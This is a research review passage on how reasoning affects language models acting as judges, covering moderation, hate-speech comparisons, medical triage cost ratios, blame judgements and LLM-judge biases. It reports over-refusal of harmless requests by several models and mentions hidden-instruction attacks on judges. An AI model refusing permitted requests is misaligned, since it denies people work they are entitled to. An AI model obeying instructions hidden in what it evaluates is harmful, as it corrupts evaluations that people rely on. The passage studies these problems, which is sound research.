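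Deliberation did not predict over-refusal across models, either. Only 26% of o4-mini's chains of thought were deliberative, yet it refused more harmless requests than any other model. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 both deliberated often, but when both deliberated on the same harmless requests, R1 refused 27% of them and Qwen3 refused 43%. The researchers attribute R1's advantage to reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless responses, including the reasoning in them. A smaller model that had only learned to imitate R1's reasoning refused just 65% of harmful requests.

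Qwen3 seems to overweight a salient word in some of its mistakes. It refused a request for alternative ways to enter a restricted building safely, apparently because of the word "restricted". It also refused a question about a marketing tactic that "slightly bends the truth". R1 answered both. But these are the researchers' interpretations of selected examples, and testing them would require pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the alarming word.

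The problem may also be smaller in everyday use, since the harmless requests came from a benchmark meant to provoke refusals. On 25 non-toxic queries from real users that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, no model refused more than 12%. One of the models, o4-mini, refused none of these, though it had refused 49% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

### Moderating posts with several harms

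Content moderation can test more directly whether thinking makes a judge neglect part of a case, because one post may break several rules. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,400 posts on which models had to identify every violation from a list of 12 types, such as insults, graphic violence and drug abuse. Of the 980 posts with violations, 81% had more than one. A second task used 2,000 posts and four different sets of rules. The rules for chat during a live esports broadcast, for example, allowed ordinary insults but not insults about gender.

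They ran two models with thinking on and off. The table also gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

| | DeepSeek-v3.1, off | DeepSeek-v3.1, on | GLM-4.5, off | GLM-4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe posts correctly passed | 97% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Share of violations found in unsafe posts | 86% | 63% | 85% | 79% |
| F1, weighted toward common violations | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
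| F1, all types of violation weighted equally | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| F1 under changing rules | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With thinking on, both models flagged twice as many safe posts, though from a low base, and found fewer of the violations in unsafe ones. Fixating on the most obvious offense could explain the missed violations, but so could other errors, such as passing whole posts as safe. If the cause were fixation on common offenses, detection of rare violations should have suffered more. The first task has two F1 scores, one that counts all violation types equally and one dominated by common types. DeepSeek's scores both fell by about 18%. GLM's fell by 10% and 6% respectively, which is only a slight sign of fixation.

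DeepSeek-v3.1 was also one of three models that labeled the posts, and human experts decided the cases where all three disagreed. Its verdicts could therefore match the labels better in whichever mode it had used when labeling. GLM-4.5 took no part in the labeling and still got worse, so this can't explain the whole effect.

Dong and colleagues recommend turning thinking off for this kind of moderation because they say it leads models away from the literal instructions. The results under changing rules don't fit that explanation well. This second task depends more on following instructions, and a model often has to ignore offensive language because the rules permit it. If thinking amplifies whatever is most salient, it should make this harder, but with thinking on, DeepSeek improved by 0.05 and GLM lost only 0.02.

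### What models consider when the slur is the same

In the moderation benchmark, the offensive words were usually the most salient feature of a post. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, studied what happens when those words aren't enough to decide a case. 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of artificial social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts varied independently in their slur, swearing, topic, number of likes, replies, and the user's race and gender.

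When only one post in a pair contained a racist or homophobic slur, people and models usually chose that post, and they decided quickly. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither had one, people took 31% longer than on other pairs, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer.

Coders then read 200 summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, half of them for pairs of posts with the same slur. The posts' topic came up in 95% of the summaries for these pairs, compared with 78% when the slurs differed. Replies and likes also came up more often when the slurs were the same, and the user's race somewhat more often (p = 0.05). One summary compared a post with 2 likes to one with 26 and described the second post's engagement as "a red flag". For a slur that Black Americans have reclaimed, Gemini sometimes took into account who was speaking and prioritized posts by White users.

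Here, when models reasoned longer, they considered more factors rather than fixating on one. Some of the added factors were useful, such as who was speaking, because the same word can be an insult from one speaker and not from another. Others seem to dilute the relevant ones. The number of likes may affect how much harm a post does, but arguably not whether it breaks a hate speech rule. Models chose the same post as a person did 51–63% of the time on the pairs they reasoned about most, compared with 75–95% on the pairs they reasoned about least. Davidson cautions that lower agreement doesn't mean the choices were worse, since the task has no correct answer and only one person judged each pair.

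The reasoning was longer because the pairs were harder, so the experiment can't show how extra reasoning would affect a verdict on the same pair. The model can also mention likes without giving them weight, and a summary may not reflect how it decided. But the likes varied independently of everything else, so comparing Gemini's choices on same-slur pairs would show how much likes affected its decisions.

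## Estimated risk and the weight given to harm in medical judgements

A model that sends more patients to the emergency room after long reasoning may have raised its estimate of the danger, or it may have given more weight to the harm of missing an emergency. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by asking models for a probability in one query and a recommendation in another. In some models, reasoning made the weight given to missed emergencies easier to control, but the paper doesn't report that reasoning generally increases that weight.

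### When to refer a patient

Suppose a model believes that a patient needs emergency care with probability p. If it refers a patient who doesn't need it, the cost is C_FP (a false positive). If it fails to refer a patient who does, the cost is C_FN (a false negative). The expected costs are:

Refer: (1 − p) × C_FP

Don't refer: p × C_FN

Referring is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Let R be the cost ratio C_FN / C_FP, which says how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. Dividing both sides by C_FP gives

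pR > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + R)

| Cost ratio R | Refer when p exceeds | Decision for a patient with p = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Don't refer |
| 5 | 16.7% | Don't refer |
| 10 | 9.1% | Refer |

A model with R = 5 would not refer the patient in the last column. It would refer the patient if it raised p to 20% and kept R at 5, or if it raised R to 10 and kept p at 12%. It would also refer if p rose only to 15% and R to 6, because the threshold would fall to 14.3%, although neither of these smaller changes would be enough alone.

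We can't tell from the recommendation alone which of these happened. The rule is equivalent to referring when R × p / (1 − p) is greater than 1, so doubling the odds of an emergency has the same effect as doubling R.

### Inferring the ratio from a model's choices

Yamin and colleagues used 1,248 versions of cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had compiled to test ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. In one of them, a 58-year-old former smoker has passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability that he needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate query, they asked whether he should go to the emergency room, yes or no. They ran six models at three reasoning levels each: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash.

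They then fitted a logistic curve to find the probability at which each model switched from "no" to "yes". If a model switches at 10%, its cost ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A rule with a single ratio generally reproduced 80–100% of a model's decisions.

The method offers a new explanation for a well-known failure of ChatGPT Health, which referred only 48% of the clear emergencies and about 10% of the other patients. GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered it, was good at ranking patients by risk. When the prompt said that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from a low implicit R rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

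That can't be the whole explanation, as they acknowledge. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow, and no choice of R can close that gap. They also couldn't reproduce the service exactly, because OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. Lowering a threshold normally adds some unnecessary referrals, so stating the costs may also have made GPT-5-mini's decisions more consistent.

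### How the ratio depends on reasoning

When the prompt mentioned no costs, the models' inferred ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favor of avoiding missed emergencies. The ratio varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. Yamin and colleagues draw no general conclusion about whether more reasoning raises or lowers it. They warn that anyone who relies on a model's default is accepting a value judgment they can't predict.

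Even a consistent rise in the ratio would be hard to interpret, because the ratio depends on the probabilities the model reports. Suppose that after short reasoning a model refers patients to whom it gives a probability above 40%, which implies R = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. After long reasoning, it refers the same patients but reports lower probabilities, so that those who used to get 40% now get 20%. The inferred ratio rises to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

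A probability is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients who receive an estimate of 20% turn out to need emergency care. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, and Yamin and colleagues again identify no general effect of reasoning. Calibration also depends on what counts as an emergency. In their main analysis, 64 of 576 cases (11%) were emergencies. When they added textbook cases and counted as emergencies those where doctors were unsure between emergency care and an appointment within a day or two, the share was 640 of 1,248 (51%). An average estimate of 30% would be too high in the first analysis and too low in the second.

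A model may also change its probability estimate when it learns what is at stake. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models for this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They averaged five probability estimates made without any mention of costs, then stated the costs and asked for a new probability and a decision. The models changed their probabilities after seeing the costs, and also made decisions that contradicted their new probabilities.

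Such a shift can look like a higher cost ratio. Suppose a model estimates a 12% risk when asked for a probability alone. When told that R = 5, it raises its estimate to 20% and correctly refers the patient. A researcher who has only the first estimate would conclude that R must be above 0.88 / 0.12 = 7.3, and that the model overweights missed emergencies. The models in the triage study are much larger and may be more stable, but the study's method can't detect this kind of shift.

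Yamin and colleagues fitted a single inferred ratio, R, to all the cases, so a rise in R would show that the judge had become harsher in general, not that it was amplifying salient considerations.

Yamin and colleagues published each model's probabilities and decisions at every reasoning level, which may still allow a test for amplification. Ramaswamy and colleagues had written each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race, sex and barriers to care, and whether the text included an anchoring cue, a detail meant to pull the reader toward a particular judgment. Fitting R separately to the versions with and without the cue at each reasoning level would show whether reasoning changed the cue's effect on the decision rule. Comparing the probabilities in the same way would show whether reasoning changed the cue's effect on the estimated risk.

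### Following a stated cost ratio

Yamin and colleagues also gave the models seven explicit ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and told them to minimize the expected cost. The table shows how closely the ratio inferred from each model's decisions followed the stated one.

| Model | Lowest reasoning level | Higher reasoning levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it | Followed it closely over most of the range |
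| GPT-5-mini | Barely responded | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | Barely responded | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but too little | Moved in the right direction, but too little |

When a prompt states how bad a missed emergency is relative to an unnecessary referral, that ratio provides a standard for judging whether a model gives missed emergencies too much weight. By this standard, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so at their lowest level of reasoning. They kept referring patients at fairly low probabilities of an emergency even when the prompt said that unnecessary referrals were much worse. Reasoning largely corrected this. Poor calibration could distort the exact ratios inferred from the models' decisions, but it can't explain why those decisions hardly responded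 to the instruction.

The results were similar when Yamin and colleagues stated the threshold directly, such as 0.09 for a ratio of ten to one, so reasoning seems to have helped with more than the arithmetic of converting a ratio into a threshold. The models without reasoning seem to have had trouble applying any stated rule. This fits the results on decision biases, where reasoning helped most when it gave the model a better basis for its answer than whatever stood out.

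The Claude results are less informative about reasoning because the lowest setting tested was "low", not "off". At every reasoning level, both models responded too weakly to the stated ratio of harms, especially when it was extreme. When told that a missed emergency was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, they behaved as though the ratio was smaller. They also responded too weakly to ratios at the opposite extreme.

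Inferring a model's cost ratio from its decisions is more reliable than asking the model to report it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four diagnosis tasks, including heart disease and diabetes. All the models, including GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions. The paper also includes a useful control, in which the prompt states the true probability of the disease, p. If a judge's verdict still becomes harsher with longer reasoning when it has been told p, a changed probability estimate is a less likely explanation.

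### Patients in a real emergency room

Written cases with a yes-or-no answer simplify triage. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 25,174 medical notes on 3,437 patients from a large academic hospital. The models' tasks included diagnosing each patient and deciding what should happen to them, such as admission or discharge. Admitting a low-risk patient is the counterpart of a false alarm in text moderation.

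The table shows how often two models got both the decision and the diagnosis right. The high-risk group combines patients at the two most urgent triage levels with middle-level patients whom the hospital admitted. The low-risk group combines patients at the two least urgent levels with middle-level patients whom the hospital discharged.

| Model | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
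| GPT-5.2 | 87.4% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 80.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 86.1% | 33.1% |

All eight models tested did much better on high-risk patients. Mehandru and colleagues describe this as systematic overtriage, or sending patients to more urgent care than they need. Thinking reduced the imbalance in GPT-5.2, which apparently became more likely to send people home. It slightly increased the imbalance in Claude, but the confidence intervals overlap, so that change may be due to chance.

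The evidence for overtriage is indirect. A model that correctly discharges a patient but gives the wrong diagnosis counts as wrong, so low accuracy on low-risk patients doesn't prove that the model tried to admit them. The comparison also leaves out 434 patients who arrived at the two most urgent levels but were well enough to go home. They would have been the best test of overweighting, because the alarming first impression turned out to be misleading.

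In another task from the benchmark, the model receives one new piece of evidence at a time from an emergency doctor's notes and rates how much it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Claude gave nonzero ratings to 737 of 787 items with thinking and 418 without. Thinking did not improve its agreement with doctors, and its ratings contradicted its own rankings of the diagnoses more often. This resembles how the accountable students found some meaning in every detail about Robert. But GPT-5.2 gave slightly fewer nonzero ratings with thinking (323) than without (354).

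Mehandru and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking in two model families, but did not vary how long the models reasoned. The results for the two families conflict.

### Arguing for one outcome or for both

A model can also estimate p poorly because of how it reasons. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had models read intensive care records from a patient's first 48 hours and predict whether the patient would die in the hospital. When gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B answered immediately, their confidence varied from patient to patient. When they reasoned first, their confidence moved close to 100%, and gpt-oss-120b's never fell below 99.98% in 3,228 predictions.

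Part of the reason is that models often stated a verdict just before answering, so the answer was already settled. This happened in 72% of gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought and 44% of Qwen's. The reasoning also tended to be one-sided. Jang and colleagues show two of ten chains of thought about the same patient. One cites only signs of deterioration and predicts death, while the other cites only signs of recovery and predicts survival. In this example, the one-sidedness did not always favor the more frightening outcome.

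Overall, though, Qwen predicted death far too often. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.519. Only about 13% of the patients in this dataset died, so even completely wrong predictions for all of them would have added only about 0.13 to the score. Most of the error therefore came from predicting death for people who survived. Qwen reasoned before every prediction, so these results don't show whether its immediate answers would have been less pessimistic.

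Jang and colleagues then added an instruction to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding. The Brier score fell from 0.211 to 0.185 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 0.519 to 0.507 for Qwen. Similarly, in safety classification, listing reasons on both sides helped a little but did not fix most of the problem.

Training had a larger effect. Jang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in three ways on another set of intensive care records. One version answered immediately, one argued for a single outcome, and one argued separately for death and survival, then answered without stating a verdict in between. The table gives two measures of how well each version ranked patients by risk. AUROC is the chance that a patient who died received a higher score than one who survived. AUPRC focuses on how many high-scoring patients died, and random guessing would score about 14%.

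| Training | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 86.4% | 53.4% |
| Argument for one outcome | 83.8% | 43.1% |
| Arguments for both outcomes | 86.9% | 56.4% |

Arguing for one side gave worse results than not arguing, even though Jang and colleagues averaged ten answers per patient for that version. Arguing for both sides gave slightly better results than answering immediately, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

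The one-sided version was at a disadvantage because every argument in its training data supported the true outcome, so it could learn to infer the outcome from the argument. With a new patient, it had to choose a side before writing anything, then rely on its own argument as if it were equally reliable. The result is strong evidence against training a judge this way, but weaker evidence about models that choose their own line of reasoning.

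After the model was trained to argue for both sides, the average gap between its predicted risk and the actual risk was still 0.18 across five datasets. The gap fell to 0.04 only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for ranking patients correctly and trained its final probability on the real outcomes. A judge that considers both sides may still need feedback from real cases to learn how much weight to give each side.

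In a final test, Jang and colleagues erased the measurements that the trained model had cited for its predictions and ran the model again. Its predictions changed far more than when they erased the same number of measurements at random. So the considerations the model wrote about did influence its predictions, at least after this training. The test doesn't show whether the model gave them the right weight.

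### Blame for an illness

Judgments of blame don't involve estimating a probability and can't be checked against a later outcome. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models about two patients who need the same donated kidney. Patient B has a history of smoking, heavy drinking, drug abuse or poor diet, and has either stopped or continued since the diagnosis. The kidney goes to Patient A because of Patient B's behavior. The models then rated whether Patient B was responsible for the behavior, for the organ failure and for not getting the kidney, on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes").

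The table compares the models' average ratings with those of people in an earlier experiment. The last column covers only the seven model families that Hosseini and colleagues tested with thinking on and off.

| Patient B is responsible for | People | Models without reasoning | Models with reasoning | Change with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.41 | +0.11 (p = .469) |
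| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.91 | +0.36 (p = .047) |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.55 | +0.56 (p = .016) |

Thinking raised the last two ratings by a third to a half of a point. The first had less room to rise because it was already close to the top of the scale. The effect also varied between model families. Ratings from Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash rose by more than 0.7 points on average across the three questions, while those from Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite barely changed or fell slightly.

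Seven families is a small sample. Each model answered ten times per condition but often gave the same rating nearly every time, so Hosseini and colleagues rightly did not treat those answers as ten independent observations. With seven pairs, the lowest p-value their test can produce is about .016, which is the value for the kidney result. The result for organ failure would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three questions.

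The higher ratings brought the models closer to the human average. If human ratings are the standard, the models gave Patient B's behavior too little weight without reasoning. That standard is debatable for blame, but the higher ratings don't show that reasoning made the models overweight the behavior.

The change could also reflect general harshness, much as induced disgust can affect condemnation. The experiment could rule this out because it had two versions, one in which Patient B stopped the behavior and one in which Patient B continued. Continuing raised ratings of responsibility for not getting the kidney by 0.89 points on average across all the models, compared with 0.79 for people. If thinking increased the difference between the two versions, that would be amplification. However, Hosseini and colleagues averaged the two versions when they measured the effect of thinking.

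In a related experiment, the kidney could go to Patient A, Patient B or one of them at random. Patient B had stopped the behavior in every case, and both patients had the same medical prospects. If thinking made the behavior weigh more heavily, the models should have chosen Patient A more often with thinking on. Instead, they chose the random option in 88.0% of cases with thinking on and 81.5% with it off, while 68% of people chose Patient A. Most of the change came from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose Patient A 33% of the time without thinking and 2% with it, and GPT-5.4-mini went from 59% to 46%.

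Hosseini and colleagues examined 279 answers in which a model rated Patient B as highly responsible but still favored a random choice. In 97% of them, the written reasoning mentioned that responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness. The exact figure is uncertain because they sorted the reasoning mainly by keywords, and the GPT models provided only an explanation written for the user. When models saw each question in a separate conversation, the share favoring a random choice fell from 83% to 64%, but it was still the most common answer. A model can therefore discuss a patient's misconduct, judge it more severely after thinking, and still give it no weight in the final decision.

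## Surface features in the comparison of answers

An answer can be long, popular or full of statistics without being right. Surface features like these are easy to vary in counterfactual pairs, and several experiments have tested whether they sway LLM judges. In most of these experiments, reasoning makes judges more accurate, and in many it makes them harder to sway. The main exceptions are comparisons in which the judge has little evidence besides how good the answers look.

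### Small models with thinking on and off

The best evidence in favor of reasoning comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested three small Qwen 3 models as judges, with thinking on and off, using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better. They showed every pair in both orders. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, gained most on the harder material. Turning thinking on raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on "Chat Hard", where the answers differ subtly, and from 77.1% to 96.1% on math and coding problems. Easy chat questions left little room to improve, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.1%.

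*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2026) also reports that evaluators' performance rose steadily as they wrote more reasoning tokens.

Jayarao and colleagues then tested the 4-billion-parameter model for bias on a sample of 1,000 items. They changed something irrelevant about each pair and measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The method largely follows *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of 12 biases in LLM judges.

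| Change to the pair | Consistency, thinking off | Consistency, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.36% | 91.27% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.55% | 91.77% |
| Attribute an answer to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.20% | 93.24% |
| Attribute an answer to a member of a demographic group | 87.80% | 93.19% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about volunteering | 89.19% | 93.76% |
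| Lengthen the worse answer | 73.86% | 83.48% |

Thinking improved average consistency for every bias. The clearest exception within a category was on Chat Hard, where consistency for the bias of attribution to a model or expert fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

Consistency doesn't measure weight directly, though. Suppose that extra length adds 0.3 points to an answer's score. If the judge detects a quality gap of only 0.2 points between two answers, lengthening the worse one will reverse the verdict. If thinking helps the judge detect a gap of 0.8 points, the verdict will hold, even though the extra length still adds 0.3 points.

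The irrelevant sentence about volunteering gives a rough baseline for how easily the verdicts change. It reversed 10.8% of them with thinking off and 6.2% with thinking on. The claim about what most people prefer reversed 13.5% and 8.2%, only 2.6 and 2.0 percentage points more. Most of the improvement with thinking on therefore came from verdicts becoming more stable in general, not from a specific resistance to majority opinion.

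Length had less influence by this measure when the judge used thinking. On Chat Hard with thinking off, the share of verdicts reversed was 24.7 percentage points higher after lengthening the worse answer than after adding the irrelevant sentence. With thinking on, the difference was 17.2 points. Lengthening was still the most damaging of the six changes. Jayarao and colleagues ran this test only on items whose answers can be verified, which should favor a judge that thinks.

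Two other results limit the case for reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on Chat Hard and safety questions with thinking on or off, so thinking can't make up for a judge's lack of basic ability. On safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model was 95.3% accurate with a written rubric and thinking off, compared with 87.7% with thinking on and no rubric.

### Larger reasoning models and superficial quality

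*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares four larger reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The table shows each pair's accuracy on three benchmarks, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Non-reasoning / reasoning model | RewardBench | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 89.7% / 91.2% | 76.5% / 79.0% | 81.3% / 65.0% |
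| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 89.3% / 91.1% | 67.7% / 79.3% | 82.5% / 67.5% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct / Thinking | 89.9% / 92.0% | 59.3% / 83.1% | 81.3% / 77.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct / Thinking | 89.0% / 92.9% | 64.6% / 77.6% | 80.0% / 75.0% |

The reasoning models were more accurate on RewardBench in every pair. Three of the four also did better on average against attacks in which an answer contains hidden instructions to the judge. The fourth, QwQ, did slightly worse than its partner.

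Huang and colleagues also tested whether a judge can change how it weighs different dimensions on request. They chose pairs in which one answer is better overall but the other is better on one dimension, such as helpfulness. They asked for an overall verdict, then for a verdict on that dimension alone. After correctly choosing the better answer overall, V3 switched to the other answer 87.8% of the time and R1 switched 95.2% of the time. All four reasoning models switched more often than their non-reasoning counterparts. This agrees with the triage experiment by Yamin and colleagues, in which reasoning helped several models follow a stated cost ratio.

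LLMBar and BiasBench both test whether a judge falls for superficial quality, but their results seem to conflict. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) explains that most LLMBar items pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that is, for example, more fluent or longer. Reasoning models did better on these pairs in all four families but worse on BiasBench in all four.

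The percentages imply that BiasBench has only 80 pairs. The two Qwen3 models lost three and four of them, which could be chance. R1's loss of 13 and QwQ's loss of 12 are harder to dismiss. R1's loss was also concentrated in three categories:

| BiasBench category | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Concreteness (specific details such as figures or citations) | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
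| Continuation (extending the user's text instead of following the instruction) | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Three other categories | 27 of 37 | 27 of 37 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models tend to work through a set of criteria, so an answer that does well on those criteria can score too high. A long, detailed answer contains many points that such a judge can credit. In LLMBar, the worse answer clearly fails to follow the instruction, and a judge that carefully checks answers against the instruction will detect this failure.

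Reasoning appears to amplify the weight these judges give to length and concreteness, and this is the strongest sign of that effect in any of the studies of answer comparison. But the models in each pair also differ in training, and R1 might prefer detailed answers even without a chain of thought.

### Writing a plan before judging

Huang and colleagues also propose a remedy, PlanJudge, in which the judge sees only the question at first and writes a plan for evaluating answers to it. It then reads the two answers and follows the plan. The judge therefore has to decide what matters before an impressive answer can influence that decision.

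They tried plans that the model wrote itself, fixed plans that they wrote for each type of task, and a combination of the two. The table shows accuracy on BiasBench.

| Judge | No plan | Model's own plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0% | 81.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 75.0% | 93.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.5% | 83.8% | 95.0% |

With their own plans, R1 and QwQ caught up with their non-reasoning counterparts. Planning had no effect on V3 and made Qwen2.5 worse. This suggests that planning fixed a problem specific to how the reasoning models judged, rather than making every judge more careful.

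The combined plans worked far better, and they also slightly raised accuracy on RewardBench. However, the fixed plans contain strong hints about which answer is better. The one for ordinary chat on RewardBench describes the worse answer as typically brief and lacking in detail. If the plans for BiasBench are equally specific, they may largely reveal the correct choice. The prompt for the second step also includes an instruction to ignore length, which could explain some of the gain on pairs that differ in length.

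*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had already used nearly the same prompt, including the instruction about length, to train judges that plan before judging. PlanJudge requires no training, so anyone with access to a model can use it.

### Majorities, authorities and position

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou et al., 2025) tested how other surface features affect the judgments of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. It also compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Half of the datasets contain pairs of answers labeled with human preferences, and the other half contain ten-option factual questions in math, chemistry, history and psychology.

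In one experiment, the researchers added a false statement that most people favored the wrong answer (bandwagon bias). In another, they presented the wrong answer as backed by an authority. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across four datasets of each kind.

| False support for the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama trained on R1's reasoning |
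|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference data | −32.5 | −20.5 | −36.5 | −27.8 |
| Majority, factual questions | −3.3 | −2.3 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Authority, preference data | −0.3 | +2.5 | −0.8 | +3.0 |
| Authority, factual questions | −22.0 | −11.3 | −13.8 | −19.8 |

Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to bandwagon bias, but their own results on preference data show the opposite. The majority claim cut R1's accuracy on one dataset from 73% to 37%, but it reduced V3's accuracy more on all four datasets. R1 was also less affected than V3 by false authority on factual questions, although the Llama model trained to imitate R1's reasoning was more affected than the original Llama.

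Small differences in this table mean little, because R1's accuracy on unaltered chemistry questions ranged from 76% to 95% between experiments. In the majority experiment, each of the two reasoning models has identical published results for history and psychology, which may be a copying error.

Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning models prefer the last answer they read. On the preference data, R1 was 11 percentage points more accurate on average when the better answer came second, but V3 favored the second answer much more strongly, with a gap of 34.5 points. To test distraction, the researchers attached an irrelevant sentence, such as one about going hiking at the weekend, to one of the answers. On the most affected preference dataset, attaching it to the better answer reduced R1's accuracy from 68% to 56% and V3's from 70% to 40%.

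Within the DeepSeek family, the reasoning model was less biased by majorities, position and distraction. These features come from outside the content of the answers, unlike length and concreteness, which misled R1 on BiasBench.

### Phrases that imitate careful thought

Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for later answers to what they call superficial reflection bias. Reasoning models learn from texts in which a long deliberation leads to a final answer. When such a model judges two answers, it may treat the first as part of the deliberation and the second as the conclusion.

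To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers. The phrase contains no information about either answer, but it shifted the DeepSeek models' choices toward the second one. V3 showed a similar pattern to the reasoning models, so the bias doesn't require a long chain of thought. They suspect that the DeepSeek models share some training data.

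The test would be stronger with a neutral sentence of the same length as a control, since that might also have drawn attention to what came next. Comparing the original phrase with the control would show how much of the shift comes from the appearance of careful thought. Position within a judge's own reasoning can also have a separate effect.

Warnings reduced some of these biases. On one preference dataset, models averaged 47% accuracy when given a false claim about the majority's view. Accuracy rose to 57% when the prompt told them to check themselves for bias, to 66% when it described the specific biases, and to 74% when it included five worked examples. Lord and colleagues found that people also benefited more from specific directions than from an appeal to be fair. On chemistry questions, though, the general instruction raised the models' accuracy from 50% to 58%, while the specific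 one lowered it to 48%.

### Credible methods and impossible statistics

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of thinking on and off for a single salient cue. A model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains, and then gives its own estimate. One source, an analyst, always gives the same figure, but in one version just states it and in another also describes a plausible method, with a sample size and valid statistics.

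They measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. If the analyst says 49% and the others average 82%, an estimate of 65.5% gives an SPI of (65.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.5, which means the estimate is halfway from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure.

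The gap in a counterfactual pair is the difference in SPI between the two presentations. The amplification, A, is how much that gap grows when thinking is turned on. These results are for chats in which all the other sources disagreed with the analyst.

| Model | Gap, thinking off | Gap, thinking on | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
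| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 | +0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 | −0.02 |

For the Claude models, these are small changes to a large effect. In the example above, the description of the method would move Sonnet's estimate by about 16 percentage points with thinking off, and turning it on would add less than 2 more. Each average comes from about 1,900 trials. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of A is about 0.02, so the results for Opus and Haiku could be due to chance.

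Qwen's gap more than doubled, mainly because its SPI for the plain version fell by 0.14, while its SPI for the version with a method hardly changed. Thinking made an unsupported figure less persuasive to Qwen. This counts as amplification by the formula, but it may well be an improvement, since a source that explains a sound method deserves more trust than one that doesn't.

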